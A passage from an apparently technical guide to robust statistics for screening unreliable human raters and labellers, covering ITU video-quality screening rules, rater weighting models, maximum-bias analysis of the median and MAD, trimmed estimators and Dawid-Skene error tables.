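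The MAD can still shrink sharply in a small pool. When the two generous raters leave the pool of nine, the MAD falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the z-score of the rater at −0.3 doubles from 1.0 to 2.0 although that rater's ratings have not changed. A second pass does make the item medians more accurate, because it excludes the bad ratings. An analyst can get this benefit safely by recomputing the medians and residuals but keeping the spread from the first pass.

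### The BT.500 rule

Television engineers were screening raters long before anyone trained chatbots on ratings. In a typical video quality test, a panel of viewers scores the same clips, often from 1 to 5, so the table of ratings has few gaps. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes the standards for these tests. ITU (1998) directed laboratories to process viewers' scores with the statistical techniques annexed to its Recommendation BT.500. ITU (2023), a later edition of that recommendation, sets out several screening rules.

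The best known of these rules counts a viewer's outlying scores. For each clip, the analyst computes the mean, the standard deviation and the *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, which is 3 for normal data. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, a score counts as outlying when it is at least two standard deviations from the mean. Otherwise the limit is √20, or about 4.47, standard deviations. The analyst then counts the number of clips on which each viewer was too high (P) and too low (Q), and rejects the viewer if both of these conditions hold:

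- P + Q is more than 5% of the viewer's scores.
- |P − Q| is less than 30% of P + Q.

The second condition means that the viewer's outlying scores must fall on both sides, with no more than 65% of them on either.

ITU warns against applying the rule more than once to the same experiment, and restricts it to small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20. But in a panel that small, no score can reach the wider limit of 4.47 standard deviations. The largest possible z-score among 19 values is 4.13, and reaching 4.47 requires at least 22 viewers. In such panels, clips with a kurtosis outside the range from 2 to 4 therefore never count against a viewer.

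Those clips include some of the clearest cases. If 14 viewers give a clip 5 and a fifteenth gives it 1, the kurtosis is 13, because one distant value makes the tail very heavy. The wider limit applies, so the 1 doesn't count, although it is 3.6 standard deviations from the mean and would have counted under the ordinary limit of two.

Pinson (2015), in *Subject Screening*, raises a different objection, which is that the rule measures agreement and so might discard a viewer who consistently scores higher or lower than others but ranks the clips in the same order. This would be a serious fault, since such a viewer judges relative quality well. However, the second condition prevents it in the main rule as the 2023 edition states it. Suppose a strict viewer scores 160 clips, 40 of them too low and none too high. Those 40 are 25% of the scores, well over 5%, but they are all on the same side, so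 the rule keeps the viewer.

Her objection does apply to a variant for tests in which viewers rate a video continuously while it plays. The first step of that variant rejects any viewer whose ratings are too high, or too low, in more than 20% of the time windows. This step can reject a consistently strict viewer, however well they rank the videos.

The condition that protects strict viewers can also protect bad ones. In a set of video ratings published by Netflix, a software fault had shuffled the scores of four of the 26 viewers. When Li and colleagues applied the BT.500 rule, it rejected three of the four. The fourth also had more than 5% outlying scores, but too many of them were on the same side for the rule to reject that viewer.

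### Correlation and bias removal

Another ITU standard, P.910, uses correlation instead. According to Viola and Janowski's *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments* (2025), the analyst computes the correlation between each viewer's scores and the panel's mean scores, and discards a viewer whose correlation is below 0.75. The analyst then recomputes the means and repeats the process until every remaining viewer passes. Viewers aren't discarded for being consistently strict, because lowering all of a viewer's scores by the same amount doesn't change the correlation.

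Repeated deletion is less dangerous here than with z-scores because the 0.75 threshold is fixed. Removing a bad viewer makes the panel's means more accurate without raising the standard for the others.

BT.500 has a correlation rule too, but its threshold depends on the panel. The rule takes the lower of two correlations for each viewer, one based on scores and one on ranks. The threshold is the panel's average correlation minus one standard deviation, capped at 0.7 or 0.85 depending on the type of test. When the cap doesn't apply and the correlations are roughly normally distributed, about one viewer in six falls below the threshold even if every viewer is reliable.

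P.910 also has a bias-removal step, because a correlation can't correct the scores of strict viewers. The analyst averages the differences between a viewer's scores and the clip means, then subtracts this average from all of that viewer's scores. This step came from a third standard, P.913, which ITU withdrew in February 2024 after moving its content into P.910. These rules are from the October 2023 edition of P.910, which ITU replaced in July 2026.

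### Weighting raters instead of rejecting them

Discarding a viewer also discards that viewer's good scores. Li and colleagues propose keeping everyone and giving inconsistent viewers less weight. They describe viewer i's score of clip j as

score = ψⱼ + Δᵢ + vᵢX,

where ψⱼ is the clip's true quality, Δᵢ is the viewer's bias, vᵢ is the viewer's inconsistency and X is standard normal noise. Bias and inconsistency play the same roles as severity and scatter.

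The estimation starts from the ordinary mean of each clip and each viewer's average difference from those means. It then repeats three calculations until the qualities stop changing:

1. Compute each viewer's inconsistency, the standard deviation of what remains after subtracting the quality and the bias.
2. Recompute each clip's quality as a weighted mean of the bias-corrected scores, with weights of 1/vᵢ².
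3. Recompute each viewer's bias from the new qualities.

A viewer who is twice as inconsistent as another gets a quarter of the weight. In the Netflix data, the model estimated very high inconsistency for all four shuffled viewers, including the one that BT.500 had kept. Across 22 public datasets, it fitted the scores better than plain averaging, BT.500 or P.913, on a measure that penalises each method for its number of parameters. ITU has since added the method to BT.500 as "soft rejection", and notes that the estimates of bias and inconsistency can help laboratories choose viewers for future tests.

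The method is not robust in the sense of having a high breakdown point, because it starts from means and gives more weight to raters who agree with its own estimates. If several raters coordinate their answers, the estimated qualities move towards those answers, so the raters' inconsistency falls and their weight rises. In the extreme case, the estimates match one rater exactly, and that rater gets an inconsistency of zero and an infinite weight. In simulations based on one of the 22 datasets, the 95% confidence intervals from the faster of the two solvers contained the true quality only 68% of the time.

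*ZREC*, by Zhu, Ak and colleagues, proposes a simpler version with no repeated calculation. It converts each score to a z-score within its clip, then defines a viewer's bias as the mean of their z-scores and their inconsistency as the standard deviation. A one-point difference from the clip's mean therefore counts for more on clips where viewers' scores vary less. The corrected clip scores are again weighted means.

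Although its full title describes the method as robust, ZREC computes its z-scores from the mean and standard deviation, so they also have a ceiling and bad viewers can mask each other. The ceiling is √(n − 1) because ZREC's standard deviation divides by n instead of n − 1. Zhu and colleagues compared ZREC with three ITU methods on two datasets, the Netflix one and a set of 180 videos judged by 20 people. To test the confidence intervals, they repeatedly recomputed the scores from a random half of the viewers and recorded how often the results stayed within the intervals. They report the following for the Netflix data.

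| Method | Average length of interval | Share of results within it |
|---|---|---|
| BT.500 | 0.52 | 56% |
| P.913 bias removal | 0.50 | 91% |
| P.913 consistency weighting | 0.44 | 89% |
| ZREC | 0.42 | 88% |

ZREC had the shortest intervals on both datasets, but the two P.913 methods had a larger share of results within their intervals. BT.500 had the smallest share on the Netflix data and the largest, 93%, on the other dataset. Neither dataset has known true scores, so these figures measure how stable the methods are, not how accurate.

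### A simulation with known bad raters

Researchers rarely know which raters in real data are unreliable, so Viola and Janowski compared the rules on artificial data. They simulated 24 viewers who each scored 160 clips from 1 to 5. The clips came from 16 source videos, each compressed by two methods at five levels. In the main scenario, they drew each viewer's bias and inconsistency from distributions fitted to 423 estimates from real experiments. In a second scenario, the viewers had almost no bias and very little noise. They then made some viewers unreliable by shuffling some or all of those viewers' scores among the clips.

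The P.910 correlation rule found every fully shuffled viewer in both scenarios, even when most viewers were shuffled. With precise viewers, BT.500 caught a single shuffled viewer only about 90% of the time, and it caught none once 17 of the 24 were shuffled. This was masking again, because the bad scores had made the standard deviation so large that few scores counted as outlying. Neither rule flagged many honest viewers.

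Missed viewers made the results less accurate. With ten of the 24 typical viewers fully shuffled and no screening, the clip scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.52 points. BT.500 kept the error to 0.27 or less, and the P.910 rule and Li and colleagues' weighting reduced it further. The shuffled scores also made it harder to detect a small difference between the two compression methods. A statistical test found the difference 78% of the time with clean data, but only 20% with ten shuffled viewers and no screening. Screening raised this to 36% with BT.500 and about 60% with P.910. Viola and Janowski advise replacing the kurtosis rule with one of the P.910 methods.

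Their evidence against BT.500 is strong, but it supports the correlation rule only for the kind of failure they simulated. Viewers whose ratings were shuffled don't agree with each other, so their errors partly cancel and the panel's mean still follows the honest viewers, even when there are few of them. Coordinated raters would pull the mean towards their own answers and could raise their own correlations with it. The simulation didn't include coordinated raters or unusually strict ones.

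The threshold of 0.75 also depends on the material. Video tests deliberately include clips from nearly perfect to very poor, which makes it easy for honest viewers to agree on the order. In the simulation, an honest rater's scores typically have a random error of about 0.65 points. Such a rater's scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the items' true qualities if those qualities have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, but only 0.61 if the items are all chatbot answers of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For those answers, a fixed threshold of 0.75 would discard nearly everyone, so the analyst has to set the threshold from the correlations that careful raters achieve on the same kind of items.

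## How far a large bad fraction shifts the estimates

The median has a breakdown point of 50%, so its error stays finite as long as most ratings are honest, but that error can still be large. If honest scores for an answer centre on 70 with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 40% of all ratings come from bad sources, the median can reach almost 80. The scaled MAD can be nearly three times the honest standard deviation or less than a third of it. A robust z-score depends on both estimates.

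The *maximum bias* of an estimate is the largest error that a given contaminating fraction ε can cause, even with unlimited data. Croux and Haesbroeck, in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, plot it against ε, from zero to the breakdown point.

### The median's largest shift

Let the honest ratings be normally distributed around 0, with distances measured in honest standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of honest ratings below x. Bad ratings raise the median most when all of them lie above it. Only honest ratings then lie below the median, and they must make up half of the pool. If the median is at b, this means

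(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2.

If 40 of 100 ratings are bad and all 40 lie above the median, then 50 of the 60 honest ratings must lie below it. So Φ(b) = 5/6, and b = 0.97. The value of b is the same whether the bad ratings are just above the median or a million points above it.

The median's shift grows faster than the share of bad ratings. The first 1% of bad ratings moves the median by about 0.0125 standard deviations, but 40% moves it by nearly 1 standard deviation, almost twice what a constant rate would give. This is because honest ratings are sparser away from the centre, so the median moves further to pass each one. At 49%, the maximum bias is 2.06 standard deviations.

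More ratings reduce the median's random error but not its bias. If 10% of ratings are bad and all wrong in the same direction, the bias is as large as the typical random error once an item has about 100 ratings. If 20% are bad, the two are equal at about 27 ratings. When an item has only three or five ratings, chance matters more than the maximum bias, partly because most of the ratings could happen to be bad.

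### Why no estimator has a smaller worst case

Huber proved in 1964 that no equivariant estimator, meaning one that moves with the data, has a smaller maximum bias than the median. Rousseeuw notes that this holds for every contaminating fraction. Martin and Zamar (1986) write in *Min-Max Bias Robust M-Estimates of Scale* that Huber played the result down and concentrated on how much an estimate varies when contamination is symmetric. Assuming symmetric contamination excludes one-sided failures, such as parsers that record every failed output as zero.

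A single pool is enough to show the idea behind Loh's proof sketch, which uses two mirror-image pools. The honest scores are again centred on 70, and 40% of the pool is bad.

1. Half of the pool consists of honest scores below 79.7.
2. The bad raters put all their scores above 79.7, in such a way that the upper half of the pool becomes a mirror image of the lower half. They can do this because the mirrored curve is nowhere below the honest curve, so they only have to add scores.
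3. The pool now has one peak at 70 and an equally high peak at 89.3. It would look exactly the same if the honest scores centred on 89.3 and the bad raters had put all theirs below 79.7.
4. Any estimator returns the same number in both cases, and that number is at least 9.7 points away from either 70 or 89.3.

An estimator that always returns 70 would be right in the first case and 19.3 points off in the second. An equivariant estimator, by contrast, has the same maximum bias wherever the true value lies. That maximum must be at least 9.7 points, and the median's maximum bias equals this lower bound.

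An analyst can do better only with information from outside the pool, such as gold items that show which peak comes from the honest raters, or with an assumption about the bad ratings, such as that they all lie far from the honest ones. An estimate that depends on such an assumption is only as reliable as that assumption.

### How the MAD grows and shrinks

The MAD is half the width of the interval around the median that contains half of all ratings. When the bad ratings lie far to one side, none of them fall inside this interval, so the honest ratings have to fill it alone. If s is the MAD before scaling, then

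Φ(b + s) − Φ(b − s) = 1/(2(1 − ε)).

When 40% of the ratings are bad, the interval must cover 83% of the honest ratings, even though its centre is 0.97 standard deviations from the honest centre. This requires s = 1.94, and multiplying by 1.4826 gives a scaled MAD of 2.88 instead of the correct value of 1. If the same bad ratings were split evenly between the two sides, the median would stay at the honest centre and the scaled MAD would be 2.05.

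Bad ratings at the honest centre have the opposite effect. All of them fall inside the interval, so fewer honest ratings are needed to fill it:

(1 − ε)(2Φ(s) − 1) + ε = 1/2, which gives Φ(s) = (3 − 4ε)/(4(1 − ε)).

The interval around the median must contain half the pool. When 40% of the pool is bad, honest ratings have to supply only the remaining 10%, so the interval becomes very narrow and the scaled MAD falls to 0.31.

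Martin and Zamar proved that these two arrangements give the largest and smallest values the MAD can take. They also found that, for normal honest data and up to 35% contamination, the MAD's worst case is close to the best possible for any estimate in the class they studied.

Martin and Zamar (1993) found in *Bias Robust Estimation of Scale* that the *shortest half* comes close to the best possible worst case in a wider class of estimators. The shortest half is the length of the shortest interval that contains half of the ratings. The interval doesn't have to be centred on the median, so a distant bad group can't pull it off centre. With 40% of ratings far to one side, the formulas above give a scaled value of 2.05 for the shortest half, against 2.88 for the MAD. With the bad ratings at the honest centre, both measures fall to 0.31.

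### Masking and swamping in numbers

The table combines these results for a rule that flags anything more than three scaled MADs from the median. All distances are in standard deviations of the honest group. The fourth column gives the distance from the honest group's centre that a one-sided bad group must exceed before the rule flags it.

| Bad share | Largest shift of the median | Scaled MAD, bad group far to one side | Distance needed for flagging | Scaled MAD, bad group at the centre | Honest ratings flagged in that case |
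|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.14 | 3.6 | 0.87 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.38 | 4.5 | 0.72 | 3% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.84 | 6.1 | 0.54 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.97 | 2.88 | 9.6 | 0.31 | 35% |

The same figures apply when an analyst compares raters by severity. Suppose honest raters' severities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. If 10% of the raters are too generous, the rule flags them once they are about 11 points too generous. If 40% are, they can be up to 29 points too generous before the rule flags any of them. The median and the MAD reduce this masking but don't eliminate it.

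The mean and standard deviation do much worse. If a share ε of the raters in the pool all have the same distant value, their ordinary z-score can't exceed √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 3 when ε is 10% and 1.22 when ε is 40%. A rule that flags z-scores above 3 will therefore never flag such a group if it makes up a tenth or more of the pool, however far it is from the other raters.

Swamping is worst in the last row. In a pool of 100 raters with 40 bad ones at the honest centre, the rule flags about 21 of the 60 honest raters and none of the bad ones. It flags those honest raters only because they are more than 0.94 standard deviations from the centre in a pool where the 40 bad raters agree perfectly.

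Bad raters can also shift the centre and shrink the spread at the same time. Suppose the 40 bad raters all have a severity one standard deviation above the honest centre. The median moves up by 0.97, almost to their position, and the scaled MAD drops to 0.50. The rule now flags 31% of the honest raters, nearly all of them for being too harsh. An analyst would see a large group of generous raters who agree and a minority of strict ones, and would probably remove the strict raters, who are honest.

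A cutoff low enough to catch a large group of bad raters can also flag many raters when all of them are honest. To flag a group that makes up 40% of the pool and lies 4 standard deviations to one side, the analyst would need a cutoff of about 1.05, which would flag 29% of raters in a pool with no bad ones.

An error in the item medians does not always harm detection. If bad ratings raise every item's median by the same amount, every rater's severity shifts by that amount, and the comparison between raters is unchanged. Detection suffers when some items have a larger share of bad ratings than others, because honest raters who scored those items will look harsh.

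### Putting a limit on the error

An analyst who assumes that at most 40% of the ratings are bad can estimate the limit on the median's error by multiplying the maximum bias, 0.97, by the scaled MAD, which replaces the unknown honest standard deviation. This estimate can be too small because bad ratings can shrink the scaled MAD. *Maximum Bias Curves for Robust Regression with Non-Elliptical Regressors* (Berrendero and Zamar, 2001) gives a small example in which 10% of the data are at 0.15, just above the honest centre. The median shifts by 0.1397, but the scaled MAD shrinks to 0.8818, so the calculated limit is only 0.1232.

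Berrendero and Zamar correct this by dividing the maximum bias by the smallest value the measure of spread can take. For the median and the MAD, the limit is then 0.16 scaled MADs when 10% of the ratings are bad and 3.1 when 40% are. The limit at 40% is so large because the analyst can't tell whether the MAD is too large or too small.

The pool's percentiles put limits on the honest median without an estimate of spread or an assumption that the honest ratings are normally distributed. If 40% of the pool is bad, the half of the honest ratings below the honest median makes up 30% of the pool. The bad ratings below it can make up between 0% and 40% of the pool, so the honest median must lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles. If the analyst knows that all the bad ratings are too high, the 30th percentile is the right estimate.

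### What happens as more data arrive

Statisticians call an estimator *consistent* if it approaches the true value as the data grow. In *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, Klooster and Nielsen (2025) proved that the median and Huber's estimator are inconsistent, settling on a wrong value, when a fixed share of the data is bad and the bad values all lie on one side. The MAD and the interquartile range are inconsistent too. If the honest data are normal, both come out too large when the bad values are more extreme than all the honest ones. For example, if the honest ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and 20% of all ratings are bad and far to one side, Klooster and Nielsen's formulas give 1.38 for the scaled MAD and 1.50 for the scaled interquartile range.

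Tukey's estimator can recover because the weight it gives each rating falls smoothly with distance from the estimate and reaches zero at a cutoff, usually 4.685 standard deviations. Ratings beyond the cutoff have no effect, whereas Huber's estimator only limits their pull. Statisticians call estimators like Tukey's *redescending*.

Klooster and Nielsen's proof for Tukey's estimator has three main conditions:

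- The honest share must exceed a threshold somewhat above one half. With normal honest data and a correct estimate of spread, their formula puts it at about 53%.
- The estimate of spread must settle on some positive multiple of the true value. It doesn't have to be correct, but if it is too small the threshold rises, and the estimator may lock on to the bad ratings.
- The bad ratings must lie further and further out as the pool grows. This holds, for example, if they are always beyond the most extreme honest rating.

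The last condition is hard to meet. The largest of 100 normal values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9, so the bad ratings have to keep moving outwards, although slowly, as the number of ratings grows. They can't do this indefinitely on a scale with fixed ends.

Klooster and Nielsen also ran simulations, with 100,000 repetitions for each setting. In two of the settings, 80% of the values were honest and normally distributed, and the other 20% were all at one point, either 1 or 3 standard deviations above the largest honest value. The table shows the average error, again in standard deviations of the honest values. Huber's and Tukey's estimators used the MAD to measure spread. The last row is for *least trimmed squares*, which averages only part of the data.

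| Estimator | Gap of 1: 25 values | 100 values | 400 values | Gap of 3: 25 values | 100 values | 400 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| Median | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huber | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tukey | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Least trimmed squares | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

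The median's error matches the formula for 20% contamination, even with only 25 values. Tukey's estimator recovers when the gap is 3, but when the gap is 1 it does worse than the median at all three sample sizes, and its error was still 0.39 with 6,400 values. This is mainly because the bad values inflate the MAD by 38%, so the estimator gives weight to values up to about 6.5 standard deviations away (measured on the honest values) instead of the intended 4.7. With the correct spread and 400 values, its error at a gap of 1 was 0.18.

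A larger bad share makes the inflated MAD a more serious problem. Klooster and Nielsen also tested 40% contamination at a gap of 3, setting the estimate of spread to various multiples of the true value. With 1,000 values, Tukey's estimator had no bias for multiples between about 0.55 and 1.3. Above that range, its error grew towards the mean's. The MAD under the same contamination and gap is 2.88 times the true value, so an analyst who chooses Tukey's estimator because 40% of the pool might be bad can't rely on the MAD to estimate the spread.

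### Keeping only the ratings that fit together

Least trimmed squares doesn't need an estimate of spread. The analyst chooses a number h of ratings to keep. The method finds the h ratings with the smallest sum of squared distances from their own mean, and returns that mean.

Beyond the simulation, Klooster and Nielsen favour it because it has a breakdown point of 50% and because of a theoretical result. Theory shows that when every bad rating is more extreme than the honest ones and h is correct, the estimate very probably behaves just like the mean of the honest ratings, so it loses no precision and the usual standard errors are valid.

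Choosing h is difficult. If the analyst cautiously keeps only half of a pool that turns out to be clean, the efficiency is about 7%, so 100 ratings give an estimate about as precise as 7 would if all were kept. In the simulations above, Klooster and Nielsen chose h by testing whether the retained values look normal. This worked well, but they say it has not yet been proved that the resulting estimate has the same ideal properties as one based on the correct h. Even so, they consider estimating the share of honest ratings an easier theoretical problem than estimating the honest spread.

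Least trimmed squares can also fail badly when the bad ratings are too close to the honest ones. Suppose that 60% of a large pool is honest, with scores centred on 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the other 40% all answer 100. If the analyst correctly sets the method to keep 60% of the pool, it keeps the bad scores and the highest third of the honest ones, because their average squared distance from their mean is only about 90, compared with 100 for the honest scores. It then returns an estimate of 93.6. The median and mean of the whole pool are both closer to 70, at 79.7 and 82.

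Croux and Haesbroeck's curves show the same weakness in least trimmed squares, which they study under the name minimum covariance determinant, in a version that keeps half of the data. Its maximum bias is higher than the median's, and the gap is large near the breakdown point. Huber's result rules out a maximum bias below the median's. Least trimmed squares works very well against bad ratings that are far from the honest ones, but the median is safer when an analyst doesn't know where the bad ratings are.

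### The trimmed mean

The ordinary trimmed mean avoids this trap because it always drops equal numbers from both ends. It can't discard all the low honest scores to make room for a high bad group. Croux and Haesbroeck derive its maximum bias, which also occurs when all the bad ratings lie far to one side. If the analyst drops a share α at each end, and ε is smaller than α, the maximum bias is

(1 − ε)/(1 − 2α) × [φ(p) − φ(q)],

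where φ is the standard normal density, and p and q are the points with Φ(p) = α/(1 − ε) and Φ(q) = (1 − α)/(1 − ε). This is their general formula worked out for normal honest data. With a quarter dropped at each end, it gives these values:

| Bad share | Median | 25% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.57 | No limit |

Croux and Haesbroeck recommend the 25% trimmed mean when up to 25% of the data is contaminated, the range they consider realistic. Its maximum bias is slightly larger than the median's, but it is more efficient on clean normal data (84% versus 64%). They found that the version of Huber's estimator with 95% efficiency has a larger maximum bias than the trimmed mean over this range. The version with 84% efficiency has a slightly smaller maximum bias than the trimmed mean, but requires an iterative calculation.

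The recommendation makes sense for an organiser who has already screened the raters and is confident that far fewer than a quarter of the ratings are bad. It is riskier in an unscreened pool, because a share of bad ratings only a few percentage points higher than expected can exceed the trimmed mean's breakdown point.

### Scales with fixed ends

Most rating scales have a top and a bottom, which limits how far bad ratings can shift the mean. This weakens the case for the median, which rests partly on the mean's error being unlimited. Suppose that honest ratings centre on 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and that 40% of all ratings are bad ratings of 5. The mean rises by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points and the median rises by 0.97, so the mean is more accurate on this item.

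The mean's shift depends on how far the bad ratings are from the honest ones, while the median's shift depends mostly on how many bad ratings lie on one side. In the next table, honest scores are again centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 10, on a scale from 0 to 100, and 40% of the pool is bad.

| Bad ratings | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | −28 | −9.7 |
| All 100 | +12 | +9.7 |
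| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | −8 | −2.9 |
| All 80 | +4 | +9.7 |

The median does much better than the mean against parsing failures recorded as zero and random clicking. It does worse in the last row, where the bad raters agree on a plausible score slightly above the centre of the honest ratings.

On a bounded scale, the mean's maximum bias is the bad fraction ε times the distance from the honest centre to the further end of the scale. The median has a smaller maximum bias than the mean if that distance is more than about 1.4 honest standard deviations with 10% bad ratings, 1.6 with 20%, 1.9 with 30% and 2.4 with 40%. In the five-point example, the distance is 2 standard deviations, so the median has the smaller maximum bias until about a third of the ratings are bad. If honest ratings instead centre on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the further end is 3.75 standard deviations away.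 With 40% of ratings at 1, the mean then falls by 1.2 points and the median by about 0.8.

The median is therefore still the better choice when honest raters' scores vary little relative to the length of the scale, when the true value is near one end, or when the share of bad raters is modest. It is also better when the software might accept a value outside the scale.

When ratings are whole numbers, the median shifts in whole-point jumps. Suppose that honest raters round their opinions to whole points, and that those opinions are normally distributed with a centre of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. About 69% of these raters then answer 3 or less. Bad ratings of 5 don't move the median until they make up about 28% of the pool, when it jumps to 4. It jumps to 5 when they reach about 46%. At a bad share of 20%, the median is still correct, while the mean is 0.4 points too high. At 40%, the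 median is a full point too high and the mean is 0.8 points too high.

When 40% of these whole-number ratings are bad, the robust z-scores on this item don't identify the bad ratings either. The median is 4 and the MAD is 1, so a bad rating of 5 has a z-score of 0.67, while an honest 2 has −1.35 and an honest 1 has −2.02. The bad ratings look more trustworthy than many honest ones, so no cutoff on this item alone can separate them.

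## Class labels and agreement between labellers

When labellers answer "yes" or "no", a single item's labels contain too little information for a robust z-score. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, the median of an odd number of labels is the majority vote. As on short rating scales, the MAD is zero whenever one label has a majority. If the vote is tied, the median is 0.5 and all labellers are equally far from it. Three or more categories with no natural order, such as "spam", "abuse" and "fraud", have no median, so analysts use the most common label instead.

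The MAD within an item is useless here, so the analyst has to give each labeller a score based on many items. The analyst can then use the median and MAD of these scores across labellers to identify whose score is unusual. The result depends heavily on the choice of score.

### Agreement rates

The simplest score is the *agreement rate*, the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. Suppose that honest labellers are right on 80% of items, whatever the true label, and that their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

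0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of items. An honest labeller and a random clicker agree on 50%. A labeller who inverts every answer is right on only 20% of items, so the agreement rate with an honest labeller is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. But two inverted labellers agree with each other on 68%, just as two honest ones do.

A labeller's average agreement therefore depends on who else is in the pool. If 30% of labellers are inverted, the average is 0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 32 = 57% for honest labellers and 0.7 × 32 + 0.3 × 68 = 43% for inverted ones. The gap is 36 × (1 − 2ε) percentage points, where ε is the inverted share, and it disappears when half of the pool is inverted. Random clickers lower honest labellers' averages less, because they agree with everyone half of the time. If ε is instead the share of random clickers, the gap between them and honest labellers is 18 × (1 − ε) points.

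The next table shows whether a cutoff of three scaled MADs would catch the inverted labellers if each labeller has 100 items and each item has three labels. The last two columns are in standard deviations of the honest labellers' scores. The last column repeats the earlier figures for a one-sided bad group.

| Inverted share | Average agreement, honest | Average agreement, inverted | Gap | Gap needed for flagging |
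|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 36% | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 61% | 39% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 57% | 43% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 54% | 46% | 2.0 | 9.6 |

The rule works when the inverted share is 20% and fails when it is 30%. More labels per item would help, because much of the noise in these scores comes from chance differences in who else labelled each item. In a very large pool where everyone labels the same 100 items, the gap is about 15 standard deviations for any inverted share below one half.

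### Labellers who always give the same answer

Agreement rates can fail to detect an unreliable labeller when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose that 80% of items are truly "no", and that honest labellers each have an 80% chance of labelling any item correctly, with independent errors. A labeller who always answers "no" agrees with an honest labeller on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. Two honest labellers also agree on 68% of items, so no cutoff on the agreement rate can separate honest labellers from the one who always answers "no".

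*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e),

where a is the observed agreement rate and e is the rate expected if the two labellers answered independently but used each label as often as they do now. An honest labeller says "no" on 68% of the items and the constant labeller on 100%, so e is 68% and kappa is 0. For two honest labellers, e is 0.68² + 0.32² = 56%, and kappa is 0.26.

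| Items that are truly "no" | Agreement, two honest | Agreement, honest and always "no" | Kappa, two honest | Kappa, honest and always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 50% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 80% | 68% | 68% | 0.26 | 0 |
| 90% | 68% | 74% | 0.17 | 0 |

Kappa does separate the two, but less clearly as one label becomes more common. The honest labellers are equally accurate in all three rows, so someone who receives a batch with few "yes" items will have a lower kappa even if they are just as accurate as the others. Kappa is also undefined for two labellers who both always say "no", because the formula becomes 0/0.

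Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) prove in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* that flagging everyone who has given only one label can misclassify nearly all honest labellers, since some may have received only items with the same true label. Short records cause the same problem. In the example with 80% "no" items, an honest labeller has a 15% chance of answering "no" to five items in a row, but less than a one in 2,000 chance of answering "no" to twenty in a row.

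Workers who give every item the same label are common. Jagabathula and colleagues found that they made up about 30% and 17% of workers in two sets of document-relevance judgements, and 9% in a set of judgements about the order of events. Some may have been honest workers who labelled only a few items, since the minimum was three.

The organiser can sometimes prevent this problem by making the labels equally common. If the labels are "first answer is better" and "second answer is better", showing the two answers in random order achieves this. A labeller who always picks the first answer then agrees with the others only half the time.

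### Dawid and Skene's error tables

A single agreement score can't distinguish an honest labeller from one who always gives the same answer, because it combines errors on "yes" items with errors on "no" items. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) separates the two kinds of error by giving each labeller an error table, or confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each answer for each true label. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable.

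The method estimates the tables and the true labels in turn:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional true label.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with the provisional labels to estimate that labeller's error table. Also estimate how common each true label is.
3. Use the tables to compute the probability of each true label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle. An item that is 80% likely to be "yes" now counts as 0.8 of a "yes" item and 0.2 of a "no" item.

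Step 3 weights each answer by how strongly it indicates the true label. Suppose that 20% of items are truly "yes", so the odds of "yes" before any votes are 1 to 4. An honest labeller with 80% accuracy is four times as likely to say "yes" when that is the true label as when it isn't, so a "yes" from this labeller multiplies the odds by 4. A "no" from someone who always says "no" leaves the odds unchanged. A "no" from an inverted labeller multiplies them by 4, because it is evidence for "yes". If two honest labellers say "yes" and one who always says "no" says "no", the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of "yes".

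Dawid and Skene's model can therefore handle labellers who answer at random, always give the same label, invert the labels or tend to confuse two particular classes. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) explains that the model still assumes that each labeller's behaviour stays the same over time, and that different labellers' errors are independent once the true label is known. Someone who labels the first few items carefully and then clicks at random violates the first assumption, and coordinated labellers violate the second.

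Coordination is the more dangerous of the two. Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 labellers and 5,000 items with three classes. The adversaries all gave the same wrong label on half of the items and the correct label on the rest. As the number of adversaries grew, the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method quickly fell to about 50%, as one would expect if it adopted the adversaries' answer on every item they attacked. Majority vote declined more slowly. Dawid and Skene's method probably gave the adversaries more weight than a simple vote would have, because their perfect agreement made them look like the best labellers in the pool. In a second simulation, the adversaries made independent errors on the items they weren't attacking. The method then withstood adversaries up to about 20% of the pool, but beyond that it was the least accurate of those tested.

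The method also depends on the initial majority vote to get "yes" and "no" the right way round, because swapping them throughout the tables and the true labels fits the data equally well.

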